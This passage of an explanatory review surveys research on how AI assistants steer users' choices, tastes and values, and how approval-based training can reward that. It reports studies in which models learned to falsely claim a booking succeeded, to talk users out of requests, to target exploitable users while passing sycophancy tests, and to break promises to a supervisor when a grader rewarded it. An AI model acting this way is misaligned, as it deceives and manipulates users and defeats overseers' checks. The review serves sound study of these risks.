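Across the four decisions, the analysts chose the answer the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Herdağdelen and colleagues also express the effect as 72 percentage points, the difference in how often analysts chose a given answer when the agent favoured it and when it favoured the alternative. Like the 36 per cent in the shopping experiment by Werner and colleagues, this figure compares steering in opposite directions. None of the analysts worked with a neutral agent, so the study cannot show how far steering in either direction moved them from what they would have decided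 with balanced advice.

Following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, since both answers were reasonable and the analysts knew little about farming. Some may have gone along with it to save effort rather than because it had convinced them. More strikingly, analysts who had already taken a position switched sides in 60 per cent of the cases where the agent disagreed.

This agent used arguments rather than compliments or faint praise, so the experiment is partly about open persuasion. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other answer. That left the other answer in much the same position as a book with a one-line description in the bookshop. In 39 per cent of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position of their own nor asked for alternatives, and in 77 per cent the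 agent gave its view before they had given theirs.

The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). But the four earlier decisions also affected the recommendation, because whether a programme looks worthwhile can depend on the measure used. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations from the agent's assigned positions on those four decisions alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time. An assistant could therefore influence a conclusion by steering the smaller decisions that come before it, even if it says little about the conclusion itself.

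When explaining their decisions afterwards, 77 per cent of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. Just over half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that six participants guessed that the study was about AI's influence, but none suspected that the agent's opinions were random.

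Wright concludes that the analysts were presenting the agent's reasoning as their own without realising it, but the evidence doesn't establish that. A person who finds an argument convincing will naturally repeat it when asked for her reasons, and she may not think to mention where she heard it. The answers do show that a manager who read only the analysts' explanations would usually not have known that an AI had influenced them.

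The study was limited to one task with artificial data, and nearly a third of the analysts had two years of professional experience or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. People who knew the cooperative's business might have resisted more. The agent also had explicit instructions to take sides, as the persuasive booksellers did, but an agent without such instructions isn't necessarily neutral. KIberblick reports that when Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the task with an agent that had no assigned positions, it chose the same five answers in 91 per cent of runs. If analysts follow an agent like that as readily as they followed this one, many will reach the same conclusions without anyone trying to steer them.

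## Can a chatbot change tastes as well as choices?

If the woman in the sofa example buys the grey sofa because a chatbot told her that velvet fades, she may still like green velvet as much as ever. If a shop offered her a green velvet sofa that never fades, she might take it immediately.

The purchase could still affect her taste later. After three years with a grey sofa, she may have grown fond of it and want grey again when she moves house. The chatbot would then have changed her taste through the sofa, even if she forgot its advice within a week. The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues ended too early to detect a change in taste.

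### Stable tastes and constructed ones

Whether a chatbot can change a taste directly depends partly on what a taste is. On one view, the woman has a fixed liking for green velvet, and any rating she gives measures it with some error. On the other view, she has no rating ready when someone asks, so she puts one together from whatever comes to mind, such as her mood, a sofa she saw yesterday or a friend's remark.

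Alexander Felfernig takes the second view of people who use recommender systems, which suggest films, music or products by predicting what a person will like. He writes that these users mostly don't know their preferences beforehand, but construct them and frequently adapt them.

Both views can be true of the same person. Someone who has hated liquorice since childhood already has an opinion of it, but she may have to construct one about a fabric she first touched this morning.

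If the woman's liking is fixed, a chatbot's compliment only distorts her report of it, and her later ratings should drift back. If she works out her answer when asked, the compliment helps determine it, and she may remember that answer and give it again. A single rating taken just after the compliment would look the same in both cases.

### How much ratings vary on their own

Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, measured how much people's ratings change when nobody is trying to influence them. Thirty people in their twenties rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5, in half-point steps, and rated 45 of them again more than two weeks later. The researchers also trained an AI system to predict each person's original ratings of those 45, using the person's ratings of the other 255 and a text interview in which a language model asked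 about their taste.

The system's predictions were off by about 0.55 points on average, and people's own first and second ratings differed by more than that. Abe and colleagues conclude that human taste fluctuates a good deal, and that an AI may capture someone's taste at a given moment better than that person would later.

The result doesn't require anyone's taste to have changed, though. Suppose a person's liking for a photograph is *T* and never moves, and each rating adds a random error:

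*R*<sub>1</sub> = *T* + *E*<sub>1</sub>

*R*<sub>2</sub> = *T* + *E*<sub>2</sub>

An AI that knew *T* exactly would miss the first rating only by *E*<sub>1</sub>. The second rating differs from the first by *E*<sub>1</sub> − *E*<sub>2</sub>, which contains two errors. If the errors are independent and follow the same bell-shaped distribution, this difference is on average √2 times as large as the AI's miss, or about 41 per cent larger. An AI could therefore predict people's ratings better than they can themselves even if their tastes were perfectly stable, because a prediction based on 255 ratings averages out much of the randomness in each one.

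The variation probably wasn't all random either. Between their two ratings, the participants answered 35 questions about their taste. They also studied the ratings of five other participants and guessed how each would rate the same 45 photographs. Either task could have changed how they saw the pictures, and the study had no group that simply waited two weeks.

This makes a chatbot's influence hard to detect. If a user rates a photograph 3, hears a chatbot praise it and later rates it 3.5, the change is smaller than the average difference between two ratings in this study. Only an average over many ratings could show that the praise had an effect.

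### Ratings that follow a displayed number

Experiments with recommender systems show that a machine's rating can shift people's own ratings towards it, even for things they have already experienced. Psychologists call this effect of a number on a later judgement anchoring.

Cosley and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, worked with MovieLens, a website that predicts how its members will rate films. Members re-rated films while the site displayed supposed predictions, some of them a full point above or below the member's earlier rating. People were largely consistent when they saw no prediction, but their ratings tended to move towards a skewed one. According to innovations-report's *Good ratings gone bad* (2003), the display could turn a negative rating positive or the reverse.

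The members had seen these films before the experiment, so the display could not have changed how much they enjoyed watching them. It may have changed how they remembered the films, or only the rating they entered. In a second experiment, members rated films they had not rated before, and their ratings again shifted towards the prediction, whether or not it was accurate. They sensed that something was wrong, since they were less satisfied when the predictions were inaccurate. Joseph Konstan, one of the group's leaders, concluded that a system that misleads users gains some influence at first but loses their trust over time.

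Adomavicius and colleagues (2013), in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, reduced the role of memory by asking people to rate things they had just experienced for the first time. In the first of three experiments, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known television comedy. Most were also shown a made-up prediction, presented as coming from a recommender system, that they would give it either 1.5 or 4.5 stars out of 5. Some saw the prediction before the episode, some saw it afterward, and others saw it before the episode with a warning that the system was at an early stage and still being tested.

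| Supposed prediction | Average rating, number shown before | Average rating, number shown after | Average rating, number shown before with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 stars | 3.48 | 3.43 | 3.08 |
| 1.5 stars | 2.78 | 2.88 | 2.83 |
| Difference | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 stars. The 0.70 difference in the first column is about 0.7 SD, larger than most attitude changes that chatbots have produced in conversation.

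The second column matters most for the question of taste. People who saw the number only after the episode had already enjoyed it or not, yet their ratings differed by nearly as much as those of people who saw it beforehand, and the timing had no significant effect. So the number seems to have influenced people as they chose a rating, without necessarily changing how much they enjoyed the programme. This fits the view that people partly construct their preferences when someone asks. It also fits a simpler explanation, that people who were unsure whether to enter 3 or 3.5 used the displayed number to decide.

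With the warning, the difference shrank to 0.25 stars and was no longer statistically significant. Adomavicius and colleagues infer that people took the quality of the prediction into account, and that anchoring was more than a reflex triggered by a number. That is plausible, but with about 30 people in each group, a drop from 0.70 to 0.25 could easily be due to chance.

The second experiment used real predictions for programmes people had not seen. The researchers showed the prediction unchanged, moved it up or down by 1.5 stars, or hid it. Inflated predictions raised ratings by 0.26 stars compared with no prediction, deflated ones lowered them by the same amount, and unchanged ones made no difference. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes. For each star the researchers added to or subtracted from a prediction, ratings moved by about 0.35 stars in the same direction.

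People gave all these ratings straight after the programme or joke, and nobody asked them again. The experiments therefore can't show whether anyone liked the comedy more a month later, or became fonder of comedies in general.

A chatbot's opinion also differs from a star rating because it comes in words. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found that graphical displays of a prediction biased people's ratings less than numerical ones, although no display eliminated the bias. Part of the bias came from the prediction and the answer being on the same scale. A chatbot that calls a film "quietly brilliant" gives the viewer no number to copy, so its praise might bias her rating less than "4.5 stars" would. But it can also tell her what to admire in the film, which a number cannot do, and that might affect how she sees the next one.

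### Telling people what their taste is

A chatbot can influence a person's taste by describing it. It might tell the woman, "You're drawn to calm, understated rooms," instead of praising the grey sofa. If she accepts that description, she has a reason to avoid green velvet now and perhaps bright curtains next year.

In *User Experience with LLM-powered Conversational Recommendation Systems*, Yun and Lim (2025) had 12 people use ChatGPT for three weeks to get music recommendations. Participants decided what to tell the chatbot and how it should explain its suggestions. One man showed it photographs with the mood he wanted, and also used it to find Japanese songs similar to the Korean rock ballads he loved.

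Some participants learned to put their taste into words. A 28-year-old woman said that she could easily tell whether she liked a song but found it harder to explain why. The chatbot's remarks about genre, period and style helped her organise her preferences. She also described the danger. When the chatbot gave a convincing explanation of why she had liked a song, she couldn't help thinking, "so this must be my taste". Another participant worried that thinking of a suggestion as made just for her would make it harder to judge objectively.

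Listeners can check a chatbot's description of a song by playing the song. One woman lost some of her trust in the chatbot after it promised a song with a "refreshing vibe" and she didn't find it refreshing at all. A man who liked a song for different reasons than the chatbot gave took the mismatch as a chance to revise his idea of his own taste. But both were judging a particular song, which takes three minutes to check. To check a chatbot's claim about her taste in general, a listener would have to think back over hundreds of songs, and the claim itself may affect which ones she remembers.

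A person's earlier likes can help to show whether a chatbot has described a taste they already had or helped to create a new one. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman that she loves sparse piano music. If most of the songs she loved before the conversation are sparse piano pieces, the chatbot has named a taste she already had. If her old favourites are varied, and she starts looking for piano music because she now sees herself as someone who loves it, the description has helped to create the taste. This resembles the self-inference that Daryl Bem described, except that the chatbot draws the conclusion for her.

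Yun and Lim interviewed people about their experiences but did not measure their tastes before and after, so we cannot tell which of these happened to the woman who accepted the chatbot's analysis. All 12 participants were in their twenties and used music recommendations every day. People who have collected records for decades might be harder to convince.

The photograph study gives some reason to doubt that people can tell an accurate account of their taste from a plausible one. Each interview ended with the AI's summary of the participant's tendencies, and afterwards participants agreed very strongly that they understood their own preferences better, with average scores close to 7 on a 7-point scale. Yet the interviews barely improved the system's predictions, which were off by an average of 0.549 points with them and 0.552 without them. The 255 ratings may already have contained most of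 what the interviews could add.

In another test, Abe and colleagues showed people ten predictions, some by humans and some by AI, of how they would rank nine photographs. The AI systems whose rankings people picked as closest to their own taste were not necessarily the most accurate. The researchers also warn that a model of someone's taste could oversimplify values that fluctuate and fix them. If so, even a fairly accurate description could change a person's taste by making it more uniform.

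### How to test for a changed taste

A convincing experiment would have to separate a change in taste from random variation, politeness towards the chatbot and the effect of hearing something more often. Music would suit such an experiment well, because people can sample many songs in an hour without buying any.

Participants would first rate 40 unfamiliar songs, five from each of eight styles, without a chatbot. A week later, they would hear the songs again and discuss each one with a chatbot. For each participant, the chatbot would praise four randomly chosen styles, whatever the participant thought of them, and describe the other four neutrally. Everyone would hear every song equally often. A second version of the experiment would replace the praise with equally strong disapproval.

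Participants would rate the songs again on the same day and six weeks later. For the last rating, the screen would show no opinions and the researchers would seem unconnected to the study, so participants would have nobody to please. Insko's 1965 telephone study already combined random praise with a questionnaire in a different setting a week later, but his students judged a proposal for a festival rather than something they could hear for themselves.

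The last session would also include new songs in the same eight styles. A participant may rate a praised song highly because she remembers that it was supposed to be good. That can't explain a preference for a new song, although she might still remember that the chatbot approved of the style. After she has rated all the songs, the researchers should ask what she remembers of the chatbot's opinions.

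The number of songs matters because a person's ratings of the same song vary. Suppose a person's two ratings of a song differ by 0.6 points on average on a five-point scale, and praise adds a lasting 0.1 points. If each participant heard only one song, researchers would need nearly 900 people who heard praise, and as many who did not, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If each participant rated 40 songs, with praise for half of them, about 45 people could be enough. That assumes random errors are unrelated and praise affects everyone equally. Neither is likely to be quite true, so a few hundred participants would be safer.

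If the praised styles scored higher on the day but not six weeks later, the chatbot would have changed only what people said or how they briefly felt. A difference that lasted and extended to the new songs would be good evidence that their tastes had changed, but it wouldn't show whether the change was legitimate. Records of what people played during the six weeks would help to explain a lasting difference. Someone who came to love ambient music after playing it every evening may have acquired the taste more from the listening than from the compliment that prompted it.

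The same design could test whether describing people's taste changes it. Half the participants would read an accurate summary of their taste, based on their first ratings. The rest would read the same summary with one invented element, such as a fondness for slow songs. If the chatbot's descriptions only help people find words for what they already like, the invented fondness should have no effect on the blind ratings. If, six weeks later, the second group liked new slow songs more than the first group did, some of them would have acquired a taste because the chatbot told them they had it.

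## Why might an assistant steer its users without being told to?

An assistant may steer users without being told to because its training rewarded users' approval, or because it absorbed leanings from its training text. An assistant can also steer people because the company deploying it told it to, as the researchers told the bookselling assistants to promote sponsored titles.

### How training on approval can favour a new taste

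Training on ratings can reward a chatbot for changing what a user wants as well as for giving her what she already wants, because both can lead to the same high rating.

Suppose a woman who loves colourful rooms furnishes her house over ten sessions with an assistant and rates each session from 0 to 10. The assistant is better at finding plain furniture, perhaps because shops stock more of it. If it caters to her current taste, she rates every session 6. If it keeps praising plain rooms instead, she rates the first three sessions 4, 5 and 6 as her taste shifts. By the fourth session she loves plain rooms, and she rates every session from then on 8.

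Serving her present taste: 10 × 6 = 60

Praising plain rooms: 4 + 5 + 6 + (7 × 8) = 71

Training that maximises the total would favour praising plain rooms. But by her original taste, each session spent on plain rooms is worth only 4, so all ten sessions are worth 40.

An assistant can change a user's taste without planning to and without anyone intending it. If its behaviour varies a little from user to user, it will happen to praise plain rooms more with some users than with others. The total reward from those users will end up higher, so training will make the praise more frequent.

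Which approach scores higher depends on how many sessions the developer adds up. After four sessions, serving the user's present taste leads by 24 to 23. After five, praising plain rooms leads by 31 to 30. A developer who scored each session separately would never reward the praise, because it scores 4 at first, when serving her present taste scores 6.

Most chatbot training is probably closer to that last case. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how chatbot use can disempower people, notes that most datasets of human preferences record short-term preferences. Training is therefore less likely to reward a slow campaign to change someone's taste, but the score also leaves out any regret the person feels a month later.

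Influence can also raise the rating of a single reply, because raters read the reply before they judge it. If a reply persuades a rater that plain rooms are more elegant, she may rate it highly even though she would have disagreed with it a minute earlier.

### Which version of the user should count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) state the problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A reward function gives each action an assistant might take a score for how good it is by someone's standards. Methods for making AI systems do what people want usually assume that each person has one reward function that never changes.

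Carroll and colleagues instead write *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′) for the value of an action *a* that takes the world from state *s* to state *s*′, as judged by a person in the state of mind θ. This state of mind includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the assistant's actions can change it. Over *H* steps, the total is

*U* = Σ *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*, *s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>), for *t* = 0, 1, …, *H* − 1

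In the furnishing example, *H* is 10. To calculate *U*, a developer has to decide which θ to use. It could be the woman's taste at the start (θ<sub>0</sub>), her taste in each session (θ<sub>*t*</sub>), her taste at the end (θ<sub>*H*</sub>), or something else.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers. The table applies them to the furnishing example, assuming also that she would rate colourful rooms 5 with her new taste and that her taste would not have changed without the assistant.

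| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Better course in the example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her taste in each session | Praising plain rooms, 71 to 60 | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Her taste at the end | Praising plain rooms, 80 to 60 | Ignores any objection she had earlier |
| Initial reward | Her taste at the start | Serving her taste, 60 to 40 | Can stop her from changing, or make her miserable later |
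| Natural shifts reward | The tastes she would have had without the assistant | Serving her taste, 60 to 40 | Rules out helping her to develop further than she would alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her taste in each session, but the assistant may not alter how it develops | Serving her taste | May leave the assistant with almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | Her taste now, looking one step ahead | Serving her taste, 6 to 4 | Misses long-term benefits and harms |
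| Privileged reward | One taste that somebody has chosen as correct | Depends on the taste chosen | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every taste she could come to have | Depends on how she would manage alone | Often permits only doing nothing |

Judging outcomes by a user's original preferences can still go wrong, although it may look safest because the assistant gains nothing from changing her mind for its own sake. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that maximises reward according to his original preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

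The initial reward can also trap people. In another example, Bob wants no conspiracy theories in his recommendations, but would want them constantly if he became a believer. If the developer records his wishes after he becomes a believer, the assistant will keep showing him conspiracy theories and draw him back in if he starts to lose interest.

ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, avoids choosing among the tastes a person could come to have. It accepts a course of action only if that course is at least as good as having no assistant by every one of those tastes. It then rules out any accepted course if another accepted course is better by some tastes and worse by none.

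Suppose the woman's work on her own would be worth 5 a session by either her old or her new taste, or 50 in all. Leaving aside the tastes she passes through in between, praising plain rooms fails the test because it is worth only 40 by her old taste. Serving her present taste passes, because it is worth 60 by the old taste and 50 by the new one. But if her work alone would be worth only 3 a session, or 30 in all, both courses pass, and neither is better than the other by both tastes. ParetoUD would then allow the assistant to change her taste.

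Limiting a system to planning a short way ahead isn't a reliable solution either. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but loses people's trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, even if planning further ahead might lead it not to. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But longer horizons also make slow influence worthwhile, as they do from the fifth session in the furnishing example.

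Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks encouraging undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are very simple and assume that the developer knows exactly how people's preferences change, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice.

They also point out that the same mathematics can look harmless in a different story. If the ten sessions were cooking lessons and the woman came to love vegetables, many people would prefer the course that scored 71, so the numbers alone aren't enough to determine which influence is acceptable.

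### Whether training finds these strategies

Even if a model would score higher by changing its users, training may not discover how to do it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by current standards. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations, then trained the model towards the best-rated ones and away from the worst-rated ones.

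In one scenario, a user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model reported the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

One model earned better ratings by raising doubts about travel, which made users less keen on something it could not deliver. Nobody had told it to discourage travel. A chatbot might raise the same kind of doubt about a green velvet sofa.

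Williams and colleagues then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model being trained stopped making false claims about bookings but learned to discourage users from booking instead. The filter had removed the behaviour that was easier to recognise but left the subtler one, which earned good ratings.

In a scenario resembling therapy, the model also learned to treat users differently, even when only 2 per cent of them would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour. It identified those users from what it knew about them and behaved well with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change, and none in this 2 per cent version.

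The results were similar with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. However, the researchers decided which behaviour the simulated users would reward, and they acknowledge that one of their four scenarios was unrealistic. They showed that models can learn manipulative strategies during training when feedback favours them, but not how often real users give such feedback.

The experiment also provides little evidence that an assistant would steer a user gradually, as in the furnishing example. Most of the training used conversations of only one or two steps. Exploratory runs of up to ten steps did not produce significantly more harmful behaviour, which Williams and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

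A model can acquire habits that score well without representing the process that scores its output (the grader). It might instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and then do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this tendency reward-seeking. It is difficult to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that aims to help whenever the grader rewards helpfulness.

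To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues gave models false beliefs. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded single quotation marks in computer code and users who preferred double ones. For the other, they reversed the two preferences. The measure was

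gap = rate<sub>*f*</sub>(*G<sub>f</sub>*, *D*<sub>not *f*</sub>) − rate<sub>*f*</sub>(*G*<sub>not *f*</sub>, *D<sub>f</sub>*)

Here *f* is a feature such as single quotation marks, *G* is the grader, and *D* is the party that disagrees with it. If the first copy used single quotation marks in 70 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour.

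The average gap in the grader's favour grew during training, though more clearly on some tasks than others. Gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives figures for an honesty test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it.

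| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the later version mostly did what the grader rewarded, even though the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite.

The experiment covered a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the supposed grader was an automated code scorer. It did not test whether models influence people. If a developer used customers' ratings as the grader, a reward-seeking model might aim for good ratings even against customers' interests, but that is an inference from behaviour in a very different setting.

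### What deployed systems have shown

The sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-known case from a deployed product. OpenAI said the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings may therefore not have been the only cause.

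*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) compares three models whose training gave no weight, moderate weight or heavy weight to producing replies likely to receive a "Love" reaction. Users of a live product were randomly assigned to one of the models, each of which handled at least a million prompts. The more weight the goal had in training, the more Love reactions the model received.

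Training seemed mainly to change the model's personality. The most heavily optimised model also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people react warmly to a friendly goodbye. This habit appeared in training that rewarded affection, though nobody would have asked for it.

Both cases show that training on approval can change how a deployed assistant behaves towards its users. Neither shows that users' tastes changed, or that an assistant earned better ratings by changing them. The evidence that this can happen is limited to mathematical examples and simulated users.

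### Leanings absorbed from training text

A model can also favour one side because of its training text, even if raters never rewarded that side. This may be why GPT-4o moved people towards a feminist position when it wasn't told which side to take.

Training on ratings can accidentally strengthen a model's existing tendencies. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a model that gives helpful replies half the time and poor ones the other half, and uses a certain keyword frequently only in the helpful ones. Raters choose the helpful replies, but their choices don't show why. The system that learns from those choices may therefore favour the keyword as well as the quality, and training will then make the model use the keyword more often.

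Raters could also teach a model to favour a brand or a style of furniture without meaning to. If the model's best-written advice on sofas also tends to recommend grey, raters who only want good advice may teach it to recommend grey more often.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether chatbots instructed not to take sides still affect people's values. They gave 200 adults in the United States three real dilemmas. In one, a person had to choose between a better job in another city and staying where their partner was happier. For each dilemma, participants wrote advice and then completed a questionnaire about their own values.

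Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The chatbots had instructions to act as a "thinking partner" without recommending a decision or advocating any values. Each conversation lasted until the participant had sent at least five messages or ten minutes had passed. The other 50 participants, the control group, read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

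The questionnaire described people with various values, and participants rated from 1 to 6 how much each description resembled them. The main score was the average rating for personal values, such as achievement and independence, minus the average for social values, such as tradition and care for others. Each participant saw different descriptions after each dilemma, and the researchers varied the order of the dilemmas.

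After the conversations, scores had shifted towards personal values more than in the control group, by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini (0.37 to 0.51 SD). The differences between the three chatbots were not significant. People mainly gave more weight to their own success and status, while their ratings of concern for others fell by only 0.01 to 0.20 points.

By the third dilemma, none of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group. The remaining differences ranged from 0.06 points towards social values to 0.08 towards personal ones. About a third of the fading came from the control group's scores rising. The published results imply a margin of error of about a quarter of a point either way, so a smaller shift could have lasted unnoticed. The median session took about half an hour, and the researchers did not test anyone on a later day.

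Rahman and colleagues suggest that the chatbots passed on the individualistic values that earlier research has found in leading models. This is plausible, but they did not measure whether the replies focused more on personal considerations. The conversations could also raise points that the control text left out, and people who had a conversation typically spent nearly four minutes longer on the second dilemma than people who read the control text. The extra thinking may have caused some of the shift.

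Even if the replies did lean towards personal values, that lean may not come from the training text, because developers also train all three chatbots on human preferences. A lean also does not always last through a conversation. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had people debate controversial topics with chatbots. The people's opinions barely changed, while the chatbots shifted towards the people's side.

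Participants' opinions of the chatbots did not predict how far their values shifted, so asking users whether they liked or trusted an assistant would not have revealed its influence. Even a brief shift could matter to someone who decides something during the conversation or just after it. But Rahman and colleagues did not score which course of action participants recommended, so it is unclear whether the shift in values changed those recommendations.

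## Does slight influence add up over weeks and across many users?

Rahman and colleagues found no sign that the shift in values they measured lasted until the next dilemma. One such push hardly matters, but people go back to chatbots day after day, and a weak push might matter a great deal if a chatbot repeats it often enough to enough people.

Some people worry that each conversation moves its user a little, and that these small effects build up because people have such conversations every day. They also argue that chatbots push most of their more than one billion users in the same direction, so the effects do not cancel out. If so, a whole society could drift towards one view or one brand, even if no single conversation looked suspicious.

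Conversational agents clearly have many users, but the argument that slight influence adds up also depends on the effects building up over weeks and pushing users in the same direction. The evidence for both is mixed.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

The best test of repeated influence is a field experiment on politics. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group spent eight weeks using a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against the user's existing view of a certain economic policy whenever that policy came up naturally. The second group used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

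Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as far. On a yes-or-no policy question, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The smaller figure is probably hard to distinguish from zero. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.085 SD. Adjusting for people's earlier answers might reduce that to about 0.05 SD. So the covert chatbot may have had no effect, or an effect two or three times as large as the estimate. Even 0.12 SD, the top of the wider range, would be a third of the effect of one open conversation.

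The average also hides how the effect came about. The chatbot argued only when the policy came up, so anyone who never mentioned it never heard the case against their view. In simplified form:

average effect = share of people who heard the arguments × average effect on those people

The arguments moved the people who discussed the policy by 0.034 SD if everyone discussed it, but by 0.34 SD, nearly as much as an open conversation, if only one person in ten did. A chatbot that persuades weakly would be little cause for concern on any subject, but one that persuades strongly when a subject seldom comes up would be more worrying on everyday subjects such as food or shopping.

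For politics, the average is still the right measure, because a chatbot would also have few natural openings to argue about a policy outside the experiment. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force users into an openly persuasive conversation. That seems right for a policy few people ask about, though an eight-week study of one policy cannot settle the question for every topic.

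### How fast the effects fade

Chatbots are very persuasive in conversations that researchers set up to test persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had leading models compete with human experts to change people's views on British policies. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved it 4.6 points further. The AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

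The AI's lead over the debaters seems to have come mainly from how much it wrote. It produced replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with coached debaters. This may be one reason covert persuasion is weaker, since a chatbot cannot put dozens of facts about a policy into an answer about something else without users noticing.

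In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants for their views again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so about 14 per cent of it remained. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

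Fading limits how far repeated pushes can build up. Suppose that a chatbot gives someone one push of size *d* each week, and that a fraction *r* of every push survives each further week. After *n* weeks, the total is

*S<sub>n</sub>* = *d*(1 + *r* + *r*<sup>2</sup> + … + *r*<sup>*n*−1</sup>) = *d*(1 − *r<sup>n</sup>*) / (1 − *r*)

If 40 per cent of a push's effect remains after a month, then about 81 per cent remains after a week (*r* is about 0.81). Eight weekly pushes then add up to 4.3 times the effect of one, and the total cannot exceed 5.3 times, however long the pushes continue.

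That version is too optimistic. If influence faded at a constant rate, almost nothing would be left after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues still found 14 per cent. If instead 14 per cent of each push is permanent and the rest fades so that 40 per cent of the push is left after a month, eight weeks of pushes still add up to 4.3 times the effect of one. A year of them adds up to nearly 11 times, and the total keeps growing.

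Under these two versions, the covert chatbot's effect would grow from 0.034 SD after eight weeks to between 0.04 and 0.09 SD after a year. That is at most a quarter of the immediate effect of one open conversation.

The calculation is only a rough guide. It assumes that the fiftieth push works as well as the first, but a user who has heard the same point many times may stop listening or come to take it for granted. It also assumes that the effect of a passing remark fades at the same rate as the effect of fifteen minutes of argument. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research because their experiments did not show whether the effects compound.

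### Little sign of it outside experiments

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for AI influence in the American midterm elections and in foreign influence operations, and found almost none. That influence ought to be visible by now if AI can out-argue the best human persuaders and any campaign can buy it.

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of that, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points. A few campaigns also used chatbots to text voters. One reported that only 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted responded, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is two or three long conversations for every thousand voters targeted. Abroad, none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on covert influence reached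 a substantial audience of real people.

Tadepalli explains the gap by calling the experiments "easy-mode persuasion", because their participants have volunteered their attention and may not hold their views very strongly. Simon (2026) likewise argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it.

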